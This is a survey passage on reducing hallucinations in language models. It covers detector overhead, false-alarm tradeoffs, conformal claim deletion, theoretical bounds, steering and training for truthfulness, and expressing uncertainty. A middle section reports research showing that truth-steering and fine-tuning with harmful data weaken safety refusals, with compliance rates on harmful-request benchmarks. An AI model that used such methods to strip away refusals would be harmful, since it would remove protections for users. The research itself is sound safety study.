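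Probes can add very little time. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Llama-2-7B took an average of 4.33 seconds to write an answer, and the probes took between 0.15 and 5.62 milliseconds to score one when they processed answers in batches. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) timed several detectors that collect their data while the model writes. With answers of several hundred tokens, all of them except SinkProbe added at most 1% to the writing time. SinkProbe added 15% on one model and 28% on another because it needs a slower way of computing attention.

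Some probes require a lot of computation. *HalluSAE* (2026) measures each method's computation relative to a single ordinary run of the model. Its own probe, which first converts the activity of 13 layers into simpler features, takes 2.3 times as much. A probe that reads every layer takes 7.2 times as much, which is more than sampling five answers.

A separate checking model adds an intermediate delay. On an A100, a common data-centre chip, *Grounding Probes* (2026) measured 53 to 81 milliseconds per answer for a small detector and 60 to 198 milliseconds for a larger model that reads the finished answer. Detection by repeated sampling takes seconds per question. Running both checkers at once on separate chips added some overhead, taking 33% longer than the slower one should have needed.

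The bank Capital One uses a probe in a live system that answers its customer-support agents' questions from internal documents. The check adds a delay because the system runs the question, documents and answer through Llama 3.1 8B a second time. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, report average delays of 88 to 221 milliseconds, depending mainly on how much retrieved text the model has to read. The slowest 1% of checks took 241 milliseconds or more. Huang and colleagues rejected repeated sampling as too slow and expensive for live use.

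### Checking only doubtful answers

A system can save money by running an expensive check only when a cheap one raises doubt. If a probe sends 20% of answers to the three-call check, the average falls from three calls per question to 1.4. But an error that the probe scores as safe never reaches the second check.

*AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) applies the same idea to retrieval. The system starts with five passages, writes an answer and estimates its confidence, mostly from the agreement among three samples. If the confidence is below 0.6, it adds five passages and tries again, for at most three rounds.

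The table compares this with always using ten passages. Each result covers 200 questions, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, apart from details such as punctuation.

| Model and questions | Correct, fixed retrieval | Correct, adaptive retrieval | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 34.5% | 34.5% | 1.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 39.5% | 45.0% | 1.90 |
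| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 32.5% | 33.0% | 1.36 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 35.5% | 40.0% | 1.81 |

For Claude on TriviaQA, adaptive retrieval raised the estimated cost per 200 questions from $0.86 to $1.42. Fixed and adaptive retrieval both took three samples per answer, but the extra rounds of adaptive retrieval raised the number of calls from about 600 to about 1,086. The gains in accuracy are also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for adaptive retrieval's 40.0% (33.5% to 47.0%) includes the result for fixed retrieval.

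The confidence score seems more useful for deciding what to withhold. On TriviaQA, 61 of Claude's final answers scored below 0.6, and none of them matched the reference answer, so withholding all 61 would apparently have removed no correct answers. But the strict marking may exaggerate this result, since it counts "Wichita, Kansas" as wrong when the reference answer is "Wichita". A model that varies its wording could lose points for both agreement and accuracy.

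### False alarms

A checker can catch most false claims and still remove more true claims than false ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a checker flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. If every flagged claim is removed, the answer loses 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so only about 30% of the flags are correct.

Of the 865 remaining claims, 10 are false, so the error rate has fallen from 5% to 1.2%. But the check removed 95 true claims along with 40 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a true one does good.

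How much a checker helps depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If a checker removes 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and 500 of 1,000 claims are false, it removes 400 false claims and 50 true ones. If only 10 are false, it removes 8 false claims and 99 true ones. A check that suits a weak model may therefore do more harm than good with a better one, so developers should test it again when they switch models.

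Capital One's system withholds correct answers along with wrong ones. Without the probe, 90% of its answers were correct. Huang and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that the system withheld 29.9% of all answers, and 95% of the rest were correct. By their figures, it withheld about 24 correct answers and 6 wrong ones out of every 100 answers.

A milder threshold withheld about 10 correct answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones. The stricter threshold withheld about 14 more correct answers but only one or two more wrong ones. Moving to the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does roughly ten times as much harm as a correct one does good. That could be true at a bank, but a developer should make this comparison for each increase in strictness, not just for the filter as a whole.

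### Checkers that reason first

When errors are rare, a useful checker must keep its false-alarm rate very low. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that letting the checker reason before its verdict can make this harder. They tested models that read a question, a source text and an answer, and decide whether the text supports the answer. One of these models, Lynx-8B, was trained specifically for this task.

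Reasoning raised Lynx-8B's accuracy from 72% to 83%, but at its normal threshold, the reasoning version flagged 17% of faithful answers as unfaithful. Chegini and colleagues then made the threshold stricter and measured how many unfaithful answers the model still caught.

| False-alarm rate | Errors caught with reasoning | Errors caught without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 46% |
| 3% | 53% | 54% |
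| 5% | 61% | 59% |
| 15% | 78% | 72% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the checker would wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the true claims among the 1,000 above. It would catch about 18 of the 50 errors when it uses reasoning and about 23 when it doesn't.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. The threshold applies to the probability the checker assigns to a "fail" verdict. Chegini and colleagues interrupted the checker's reasoning at each step and found that this probability kept rising in cases that ended as false alarms. By the end, the checker assigned many wrong verdicts as high a probability as the right ones, so a stricter threshold couldn't separate them.

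The finding is clearest for Lynx-8B, which caught fewer errors with reasoning on all six of the test's question sets at a 1% false-alarm rate. It is less clear for general reasoning models. With reasoning, the average share of errors caught by QwQ-32B fell from 52% to 39%, but the averages imply that one question set, HaluEval, makes up about two-thirds of the test. Across the other five sets, the unweighted average was 25% with reasoning and 22% without. On one of those five, CovidQA, reasoning raised the share caught from 27% to 71%.

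Averaging the scores from one run with reasoning and one without worked well. On CovidQA, this let QwQ-32B catch 79% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate. It requires a second run, but the run without reasoning is short. A developer should compare checkers at the false-alarm rate that the product can tolerate, because the checker with the highest overall accuracy may not catch the most errors at that rate.

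### Deleting claims from long answers

Withholding a whole page because of one doubtful sentence wastes the rest of it. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality, which deletes individual claims and gives a statistical guarantee about what is left. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) and later papers describe the procedure, which in outline works like this:

1. The model answers n questions for calibration. A program splits each answer into single claims and gives every claim a confidence score.
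2. A grader marks each claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, the system records the score of the highest-scoring false claim. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value.
4. The system sorts these n values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here 1 − α is the target, such as 95%.
5. In new answers, it deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

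The method guarantees that at least 95% of new answers will contain no false claims after deletion. This holds because, if a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The guarantee doesn't apply if users ask other kinds of questions. Any mistakes the grader made also affect it.

Such a high target is hard to meet for whole answers. If each of 20 claims independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 82%. A few confident errors can also raise the threshold, which makes the system delete more from future answers. With 30 calibration answers and a target of 95%, the formula selects the highest of the 30 values, so the threshold depends entirely on the most confident false claim in those answers.

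*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that researchers judge the method by how many claims survive, since an answer with no claims automatically meets the guarantee. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) had three small models write long answers about eight subjects, such as cities, films and inventions. With a target of only 80%, the original method deleted 82% of the correct claims that Mistral 7B made and 81% of those from Gemma 3 12B. The average answer kept about four or five claims.

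Weak confidence scores explain much of the loss of true claims. Fewer than one in five of Mistral's claims were false, but even the best of the six scores tested ranked many false claims above true ones. A threshold high enough to remove those false claims also removed most of the true ones.

The original method also treats subjects unequally, because it guarantees the target only on average. After deletion, 88% of Gemma's answers about films contained no false claims, compared with 65% of its answers about artworks. Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small network to adjust the threshold to each question, which brought all eight subjects to between 78% and 81%. The adjusted method still deleted about as many correct claims, so the answers were not much longer.

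A newer model doesn't avoid the problem. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B in a system that decides for itself when to search again. These are the results with a target of 95%:

| Model and questions | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Remaining answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
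| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

With the filter, users of GPT-6 Luna would get answers to 17 in 100 questions from Natural Questions, and about 15 of those answers would be fully supported. Without it, they would get 100 answers, 65 of them fully supported. The filter meets its 95% target only because an empty answer counts as fully supported. Of the answers users would see, 89% would be fully supported.

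The confidence score is probably again a large part of the reason. Rehman and Yeh calculate it by multiplying the similarity between the search query and a passage by the similarity between that passage and the claim. A false claim about the right subject can score highly on both. The test was also small, with 60 questions per set, half of them used for calibration. Because each model graded its own claims, the table can't be used to tell which of the two is more reliable.

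## Changing training or internal signals to favour truth

Checks filter what a model writes without changing the model. Developers can also try to make the model itself produce fewer falsehoods by changing what it learns from or adjusting its internal activity as it writes. Theorists have identified some of the unavoidable tradeoffs of these changes, and experiments have found side effects that the theory doesn't cover.

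### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Later stages, such as training on human preferences, shape how it replies. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a model should hallucinate immediately after pretraining even if its training text contains no errors.

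The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern could predict. One example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read the fact can't work it out, and most invented sentences of this kind would be false.

The argument uses Alan Turing and I. J. Good's statistical estimate that, in a large sample, the share of items appearing exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. For example, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would give birthdays that the training text lacks.

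A model that imitates those sources well will also produce unfamiliar birthdays about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these will be false, because nothing in its training shows which unfamiliar birthdays are true and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person.

Kalai and Vempala's bound is, in outline,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − small terms.

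In this theorem, a model is calibrated if it generates statements about as often as they occur in ordinary text. For example, the statements that it generates once in a million tries should occur, on average, once in a million statements. This differs from earlier sections, which called a model calibrated if its stated confidence matched its success rate.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2026 to models that answer questions and can abstain. Let s be the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only once, N the number of training examples, E the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ a measure of miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of questions that the model answers wrongly is at least

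s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 18%. With only a million examples, it drops to about 8%, so the common summary that 20% of facts appearing once means 20% errors holds only for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models have an error rate no higher than about s, so no argument of this kind could give a much higher bound.

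### How later training escapes

The theorem assumes that the training examples contain no errors and come from the same source as the questions, that each answer is independent of the others, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations where these assumptions fail.

The theorem doesn't explain errors about facts that the training text repeats, such as the capitals of countries, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. It also doesn't explain invented references, because most publications appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity. They also see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document in its prompt, because it could compare its answer with the document.

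Calibration is the easiest assumption for developers to drop. Pretraining encourages it because any simple rescaling of the model's probabilities that matched the text better would also improve the training score. Later training need not preserve it. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. If 80% of the training examples give an answer, such a model has a δ of 0.8, and the bound falls below zero. A useful model would abstain only on facts it had hardly seen.

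Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They go further in the 2026 paper and write that fully trained models "should be poorly calibrated" in this sense.

Kalai and Vempala give the example of GPT-4, whose later training reduced hallucinations but made it less calibrated. However, OpenAI measured this on a multiple-choice test, where calibration has its ordinary meaning. A model can stop generating obscure birthdays and still report accurate confidence when asked, so Kalai and Vempala's theorem is not a reason to avoid calibrated confidence scores.

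### Repeating some facts on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on models whose training data they controlled. They first trained simple models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 film records. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the share of these records because the models also became less calibrated.

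Miao and Kearns deliberately made models less calibrated. They trained T5-Small, a small language model from 2019, on invented biographies, about 28% of which appeared once. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40% from its level just before the change.

The model's accuracy at completing facts on request stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, and this result suggests that they sometimes remove too many.

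Late repetition also helped T5-Large, but it made GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large hallucinate more. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8% to 10%. Current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, but all four models are so old and small that the experiment is a poor guide to what a current model would do.

Miao and Kearns think repeating examples works because it makes the model overconfident about them. The model then produces those examples more often and makes fewer statements about facts it barely learned. They warn that it may keep returning to the repeated facts when it writes freely. Some of the gain may therefore come from less varied output, though they don't report a measure of variety.

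### Avoiding errors against covering everything valid

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a model must narrow its output to avoid errors. In their abstract setting, a "language" is an infinite set of valid statements. A model has a list of candidate languages but no information about which is the true one, and it learns from a growing random sample of valid statements. They ask for two things as the sample grows:

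- Consistency: the model can eventually output only valid statements that it hasn't already seen.
- Breadth: the model can eventually output every valid statement that it hasn't already seen.

Consistency alone is always possible, but they proved that, for most lists of candidates, no model that writes one token at a time can have both.

The difficulty appears in a simple case with infinitely many topics and infinitely many statements on each. The valid statements may cover only topic 1, or topics 1 and 2, and so on, or they may cover every topic. A model that has seen examples only from topics 1 to 7 may produce falsehoods if it writes about topic 8. If it always waits for an example before taking up a new topic, it produces no falsehoods. But if every topic is valid, it will always leave out infinitely many valid statements.

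Kalavasis and colleagues also considered a weaker breadth requirement that lets a model miss any finite number of valid statements. A model whose range of output eventually stops changing still can't meet this requirement without errors, so it must miss infinitely many valid statements if it is to be error-free.

This may be less serious than it sounds, because an infinite set can be a tiny share of a larger one. For example, there are infinitely many multiples of a billion, but they make up only a billionth of the whole numbers.

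*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) measures the share of valid statements a model can produce. In its setting, an opponent reveals valid statements one at a time, and the model must produce a new statement after each one. If the valid statements are ranked, for example by importance, a model that eventually stops making errors can always cover half of them. Even a model given all the valid statements at the start could not guarantee more, because the opponent can reveal the other half first. By this measure, avoiding errors does not reduce breadth.

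A stricter measure is calculated separately for every large region, so good coverage of one subject can't make up for a gap in another. The best coverage that can be guaranteed then ranges from half to zero, depending on the list of candidates. In the worst cases, a model that eventually stops making errors can leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty, so its output could look varied overall but contain almost nothing on some subjects.

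Tolerating a few errors sometimes lets a model cover more statements on time. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds a deadline for each statement, with earlier deadlines for more important ones. For some lists, any model that eventually stops making errors can end up covering a zero share on time, however generous the deadlines. If the error rate only has to shrink towards zero, a model can cover half on time, provided that the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank.

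But *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a list for which the share stays at zero no matter how much error is tolerated, so accepting more falsehoods doesn't automatically make a model's output broader.

These theorems describe what happens after unlimited time on worst-case lists of candidates, so they don't show how much breadth an actual chatbot loses. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a model can achieve both consistency and breadth for every list in their setting if it also learns from statements marked as invalid. Developers already provide some of these examples through human feedback after pretraining.

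### Shorter answers and less variety

Training that rewards a model only for its share of supported claims can encourage it to make fewer claims. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 16 of them, or 80%, are supported. If the model keeps only its five safest claims and all are supported, the share rises to 100% and the reward increases, but the reader gets five supported claims instead of 16.

A loss of variety is easier to overlook because a fact-checker grades one answer at a time. A model that always replies "Marie Curie" when asked to name a chemist is never wrong. A developer can detect this loss by asking the same open question many times before and after the change and counting the different correct answers.

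### More truthful, less safe

A developer can also steer a model by adjusting its internal activity while it writes, without changing its training. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and inference-time intervention (ITI) strengthens those whose activity is associated with true answers. TruthX learns a "truthful" direction in the model's internal activity and pushes the activity that way.

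In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches, changing training and changing internal signals, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but also weakened its safety refusals. The model complied more often with the harmful requests in two test sets, AdvBench and StrongReject.

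Llama 2 models steered with inference-time intervention (ITI), including the largest (70 billion parameters), gave unsafe replies to between 8% and 26% of harmful requests. The results for Llama 2 leave out the unmodified models, so they don't show how many of the unsafe replies were due to ITI.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small add-on that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer TruthfulQA questions falsely, then applied it in reverse at increasing strength.

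| Strength of steering | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At steering strengths up to 2, the model stayed fairly safe but became barely more truthful. At 5, its accuracy rose by 12 points, but it complied with most harmful requests. Since accuracy rose, the steering hadn't simply broken the model. However, strong steering in any direction might weaken refusals, and the experiment didn't include a random direction of equal strength for comparison.

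Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the effect to shared attention heads. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much less likely the true and false answers became. If the false answer's probability fell more, they classed the head as supporting falsehoods. They used the same method to find heads that support refusing harmful requests. The two groups overlapped, so weakening the heads that support falsehoods would also weaken refusals.

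To test this, they suppressed the 20 most important shared heads in the unmodified model, and it complied with more harmful requests. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because suppressing heads that support refusal should weaken refusals whether or not those heads also support falsehoods. A comparison with refusal heads outside the overlap would be more informative.

### Protecting refusals during training

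Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety refusals, and Mahmoud and colleagues designed a method to counter this. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into simpler features, to identify the features linked to refusal. At each training step, the method removes the part of the update that would alter those features. A proposed update g becomes g − Π(g), where Π(g) is the part of g within the refusal features.

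Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions, once with only harmless data and once with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. For comparison, they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model.

| Training | Average accuracy, seven tests | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
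| LoRA, harmless data | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Protected, harmless data | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| LoRA, some harmful data | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Protected, some harmful data | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

The protection cost one or two points of accuracy and kept refusals almost intact, even with harmful examples in the data. (Mahmoud and colleagues also claim a 19-point gain in accuracy over another baseline, but their own seven scores for it average 68.7%, not the 56.15% they print, so the gain is about 6 points.)

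The protected model ranked the one true option first on 36.5% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 34.8% before training and 33.2% with LoRA. So the remedy is compatible with a small gain in truthfulness, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't combine it with ITI or TruthX, the methods that caused the problem. A developer who steers a model towards truth should therefore repeat its safety tests at the steering strength the product will use.

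### The components that decide whether to answer

Steering can also target the decision to answer or abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026) looked for the components behind this decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They studied a narrow kind of hallucination, in which a model answers a question that has no answer or whose supporting text is missing.

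Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible word. Nguyen and colleagues take the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtract the highest among words that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". They predict that the model will answer if the difference is positive and abstain otherwise, which was correct in 97.6% of cases.

To find the responsible components, they attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every MLP layer, the other main kind of component. They trained the gates to make the model answer the answerable questions and abstain on the rest. Then they added pressure on all the gates to open and, separately, to close. Most gates moved in the direction of the pressure. The components whose gates did not made up the "circuit", typically about 5% of all components.

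Components that make a model more likely to abstain tend to act in later layers than those that make it more likely to answer, and are often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. This may explain the earlier finding that a model can answer a question even when its internal signals indicate that the question is unanswerable.

Nguyen and colleagues amplified each group up to threefold. They also trained a small classifier that uses the circuit's activity to determine whether the model should answer, without altering the circuit.

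| Method | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify components that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify components that favour abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Classifier that reads the circuit | 12.7% | about 25% |

The last figure is an inference from the classifier's overall accuracy of 81.4%, assuming equal numbers of the two kinds of question.

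Amplification traded one error for the other at about one to one, much as moving a confidence threshold does. The classifier reduced both errors because it separated the two kinds of question better, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.78 for the model's own scores. A developer with access to a model's internal activity would therefore do better to read this circuit than to amplify part of it.

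Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the output of the abstaining components was multiplied by a thousand. Developers therefore can't guarantee abstention by amplifying those components.

The circuit may matter less than the classifier's success suggests. HaMI, an earlier detector that reads the model's full internal activity, averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on the same tests. But an equal number of randomly chosen components outside the circuit gave only 0.76, so the circuit does hold much of the useful signal in a small number of components.

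The classifier also worked on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on. Across 12 models, including two with 27 and 35 billion parameters, it beat the model's own scores in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 6.9 percentage points of accuracy. But these tests all measure whether the classifier can recognise questions that can't be answered, so they don't show whether it would stop a model from inventing a birthday that is on record but that the model never learned.

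## Expressing doubt instead of declining

Most of the methods so far have the model either answer or decline. A model can also answer while admitting that it is uncertain. Yona and colleagues propose a goal they call "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the model's wording should match its internal confidence. They count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", is not one.

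### What a hedge can save

The model in the earlier example has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, so the system has to treat its right and wrong answers alike. If the system states 100 answers plainly, the user gets 60 correct answers and 40 confident errors. If it abstains, the user gets neither. If it hedges, the user still gets the 60 correct answers, but they carry the same warning as the 40 wrong ones.

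Whether hedging is better than abstaining depends on how much harm a hedged error still does, which depends on how readers react to the hedge. If a hedged correct answer earns 1 point and a hedged error loses h points, hedging scores 60 − 40h and abstaining scores 0, so hedging is better when h is below 1.5. If a plainly stated error loses 3 points, the hedge has to remove more than half of the harm. If it loses 9, the hedge has to remove more than five-sixths.

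### Measuring internal confidence

To measure a model's internal confidence in an answer A, Yona and colleagues ask the same question k more times and count the conflicts:

confidence in A = 1 − (number of repeated answers that contradict A) / k.

"1961" and "August 4, 1961" don't contradict each other. If four of ten repeated answers contradict A, the confidence is 0.6.

The "decisiveness" of a claim's wording is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. A second model estimates this probability. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and the answering model's confidence across the claims in a response. For a single claim with a confidence of 0.6 and a decisiveness of 0.95, faithfulness is 0.65.

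A model that always sounds certain would score well on questions where it is confident, so the final score gives equal weight to each level of confidence. A score of 0.5 means that the model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

They argue that faithful wording is easier to achieve than separating truth from error. A model may lack the facts it needs to recognise a false answer, but to hedge faithfully it only has to detect its own confidence, which depends on nothing outside the model, and choose words to match. A developer can check the result by asking the model again, without knowing the right answer. The model's confidence could also help an agent decide when to search.

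A model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names somebody obscure, instead of detecting its own confidence. A hedge that faithfully reports the model's confidence can also mislead. If the model is right only 30% of the time when its internal confidence is 60%, the hedge overstates its reliability. The example above avoids this problem by assuming good calibration.

### Errors that stay confident

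If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its internal confidence is 1, and faithful wording presents the error as certain. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them. These mistakes may be common, since many wrong answers were consistent enough to pass the two-answer check described earlier.

Another objection is that redefining hallucination to exclude hedged errors lowers the count without removing any false statements. Someone who reads "I think it was 12 March" still has the wrong date if the event happened on 9 May.

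Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for the same definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, but their results show how much the count can depend on labels. They re-asked questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and settings. They sorted the errors into three groups, first using prompts that asked only for an answer, then adding a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know".

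| Type of error | Answer-only prompts | With "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Some version of the question gets a correct answer | 62% | 64% |
| Never correct, always confident | 36% | 4% |
| Never correct, but doubtful at least once | 2% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues count only the first two groups as hallucinations, so the share of errors counted as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%. But they put an error in the third group if the model expresses doubt in reply to any one of the prompts, even if its original answer was confident. The share could therefore have fallen without any change in the original answers.

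The confident errors that remained were also harder to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of the "always confident" group before the change and 50% after it, though the second figure is based on few errors and varied widely between detectors. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each group separately, which prevents developers from mistaking newly hedged errors for corrected ones.

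### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence figure with every answer. Let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, 0.20 if it states 100% and zero if it states 0%, so stating the true chance gives the highest reward. In general, stating the true chance p gives an average reward of p², so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only the Brier term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

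The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with supporting passages, after removing one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and six other question sets. Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Reward for accuracy only | Reward for accuracy and confidence |
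|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other sets | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The added reward barely reduced accuracy and made the stated confidence far more useful. But on unfamiliar question sets, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The AUROC was also slightly below the 0.71 in the simulation described earlier, so a strict confidence threshold would still withhold many correct answers.

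The average reply also grew from 92 tokens to 249, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a figure. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.09, still much lower than the 0.37 from accuracy training alone.

A variant trained on mathematics lost more accuracy. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model. With this step, its calibration error on other subjects was 0.18 instead of 0.25, but its accuracy was 43.8% instead of 50.9%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward.

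Damani and colleagues train a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, whereas faithful uncertainty requires stated confidence to match the model's internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for faithful uncertainty in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The model gives each sentence a confidence figure and receives a higher reward if the figure matches the agreement among its repeated answers. It receives an additional reward for correctly predicting how close the match will be. Another model then rewrites the figures as hedges.

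Llama-3.1-8B's average across ten datasets on a revised version of the faithfulness score rose from 0.60 to 0.82, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.54 to 0.83, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. Two small models therefore outscored much larger ones, which supports the claim that faithful wording is achievable.

However, the two goals can conflict. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the extra credit made Llama's stated confidence more faithful but made its internal confidence a worse predictor of correctness (a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20, where lower is better). Qwen improved on both measures.

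### When a request for honesty produces abstention

Prompting a model to be honest about its certainty takes fewer resources than training it, but the model may respond by abstaining. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) tested such a prompt in a retrieval system with 30 multiple-choice questions, each with "I don't know" as an option. The prompt also told the model how similar the question was to the retrieved text.

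With relevant documents, GPT-4.1 gave confident answers to 22 of the 30 questions under an ordinary prompt and to 12 under the new one. With incomplete documents, the number fell from 19 to 6. The relevant documents were written to contain a full answer, so the new prompt made the model more cautious even when the evidence was available.

At most four of the ten lost answers could have been correct facts, because only four of the 30 questions have a factual answer. The rest are mostly about preferences, opinions and morals, such as whether it is wrong to peek at an opponent's cards in poker, and more caution may be an improvement there. A developer who tries such a prompt should test it on factual questions with good documents, and count hedged answers separately from abstentions.

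### How people respond

Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that their proposal doesn't apply to creative writing, and that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without cluttering the whole response. Their reply addresses the annoyance of constant hedging, but not the concern that people may prefer confident answers to factual questions too.

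Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mixture of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, abstentions. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then abstentions, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining an abstention made it more acceptable only when abstentions were infrequent. The experiment didn't test hedged answers, but it suggests that training on user satisfaction could favour a false answer over an abstention.

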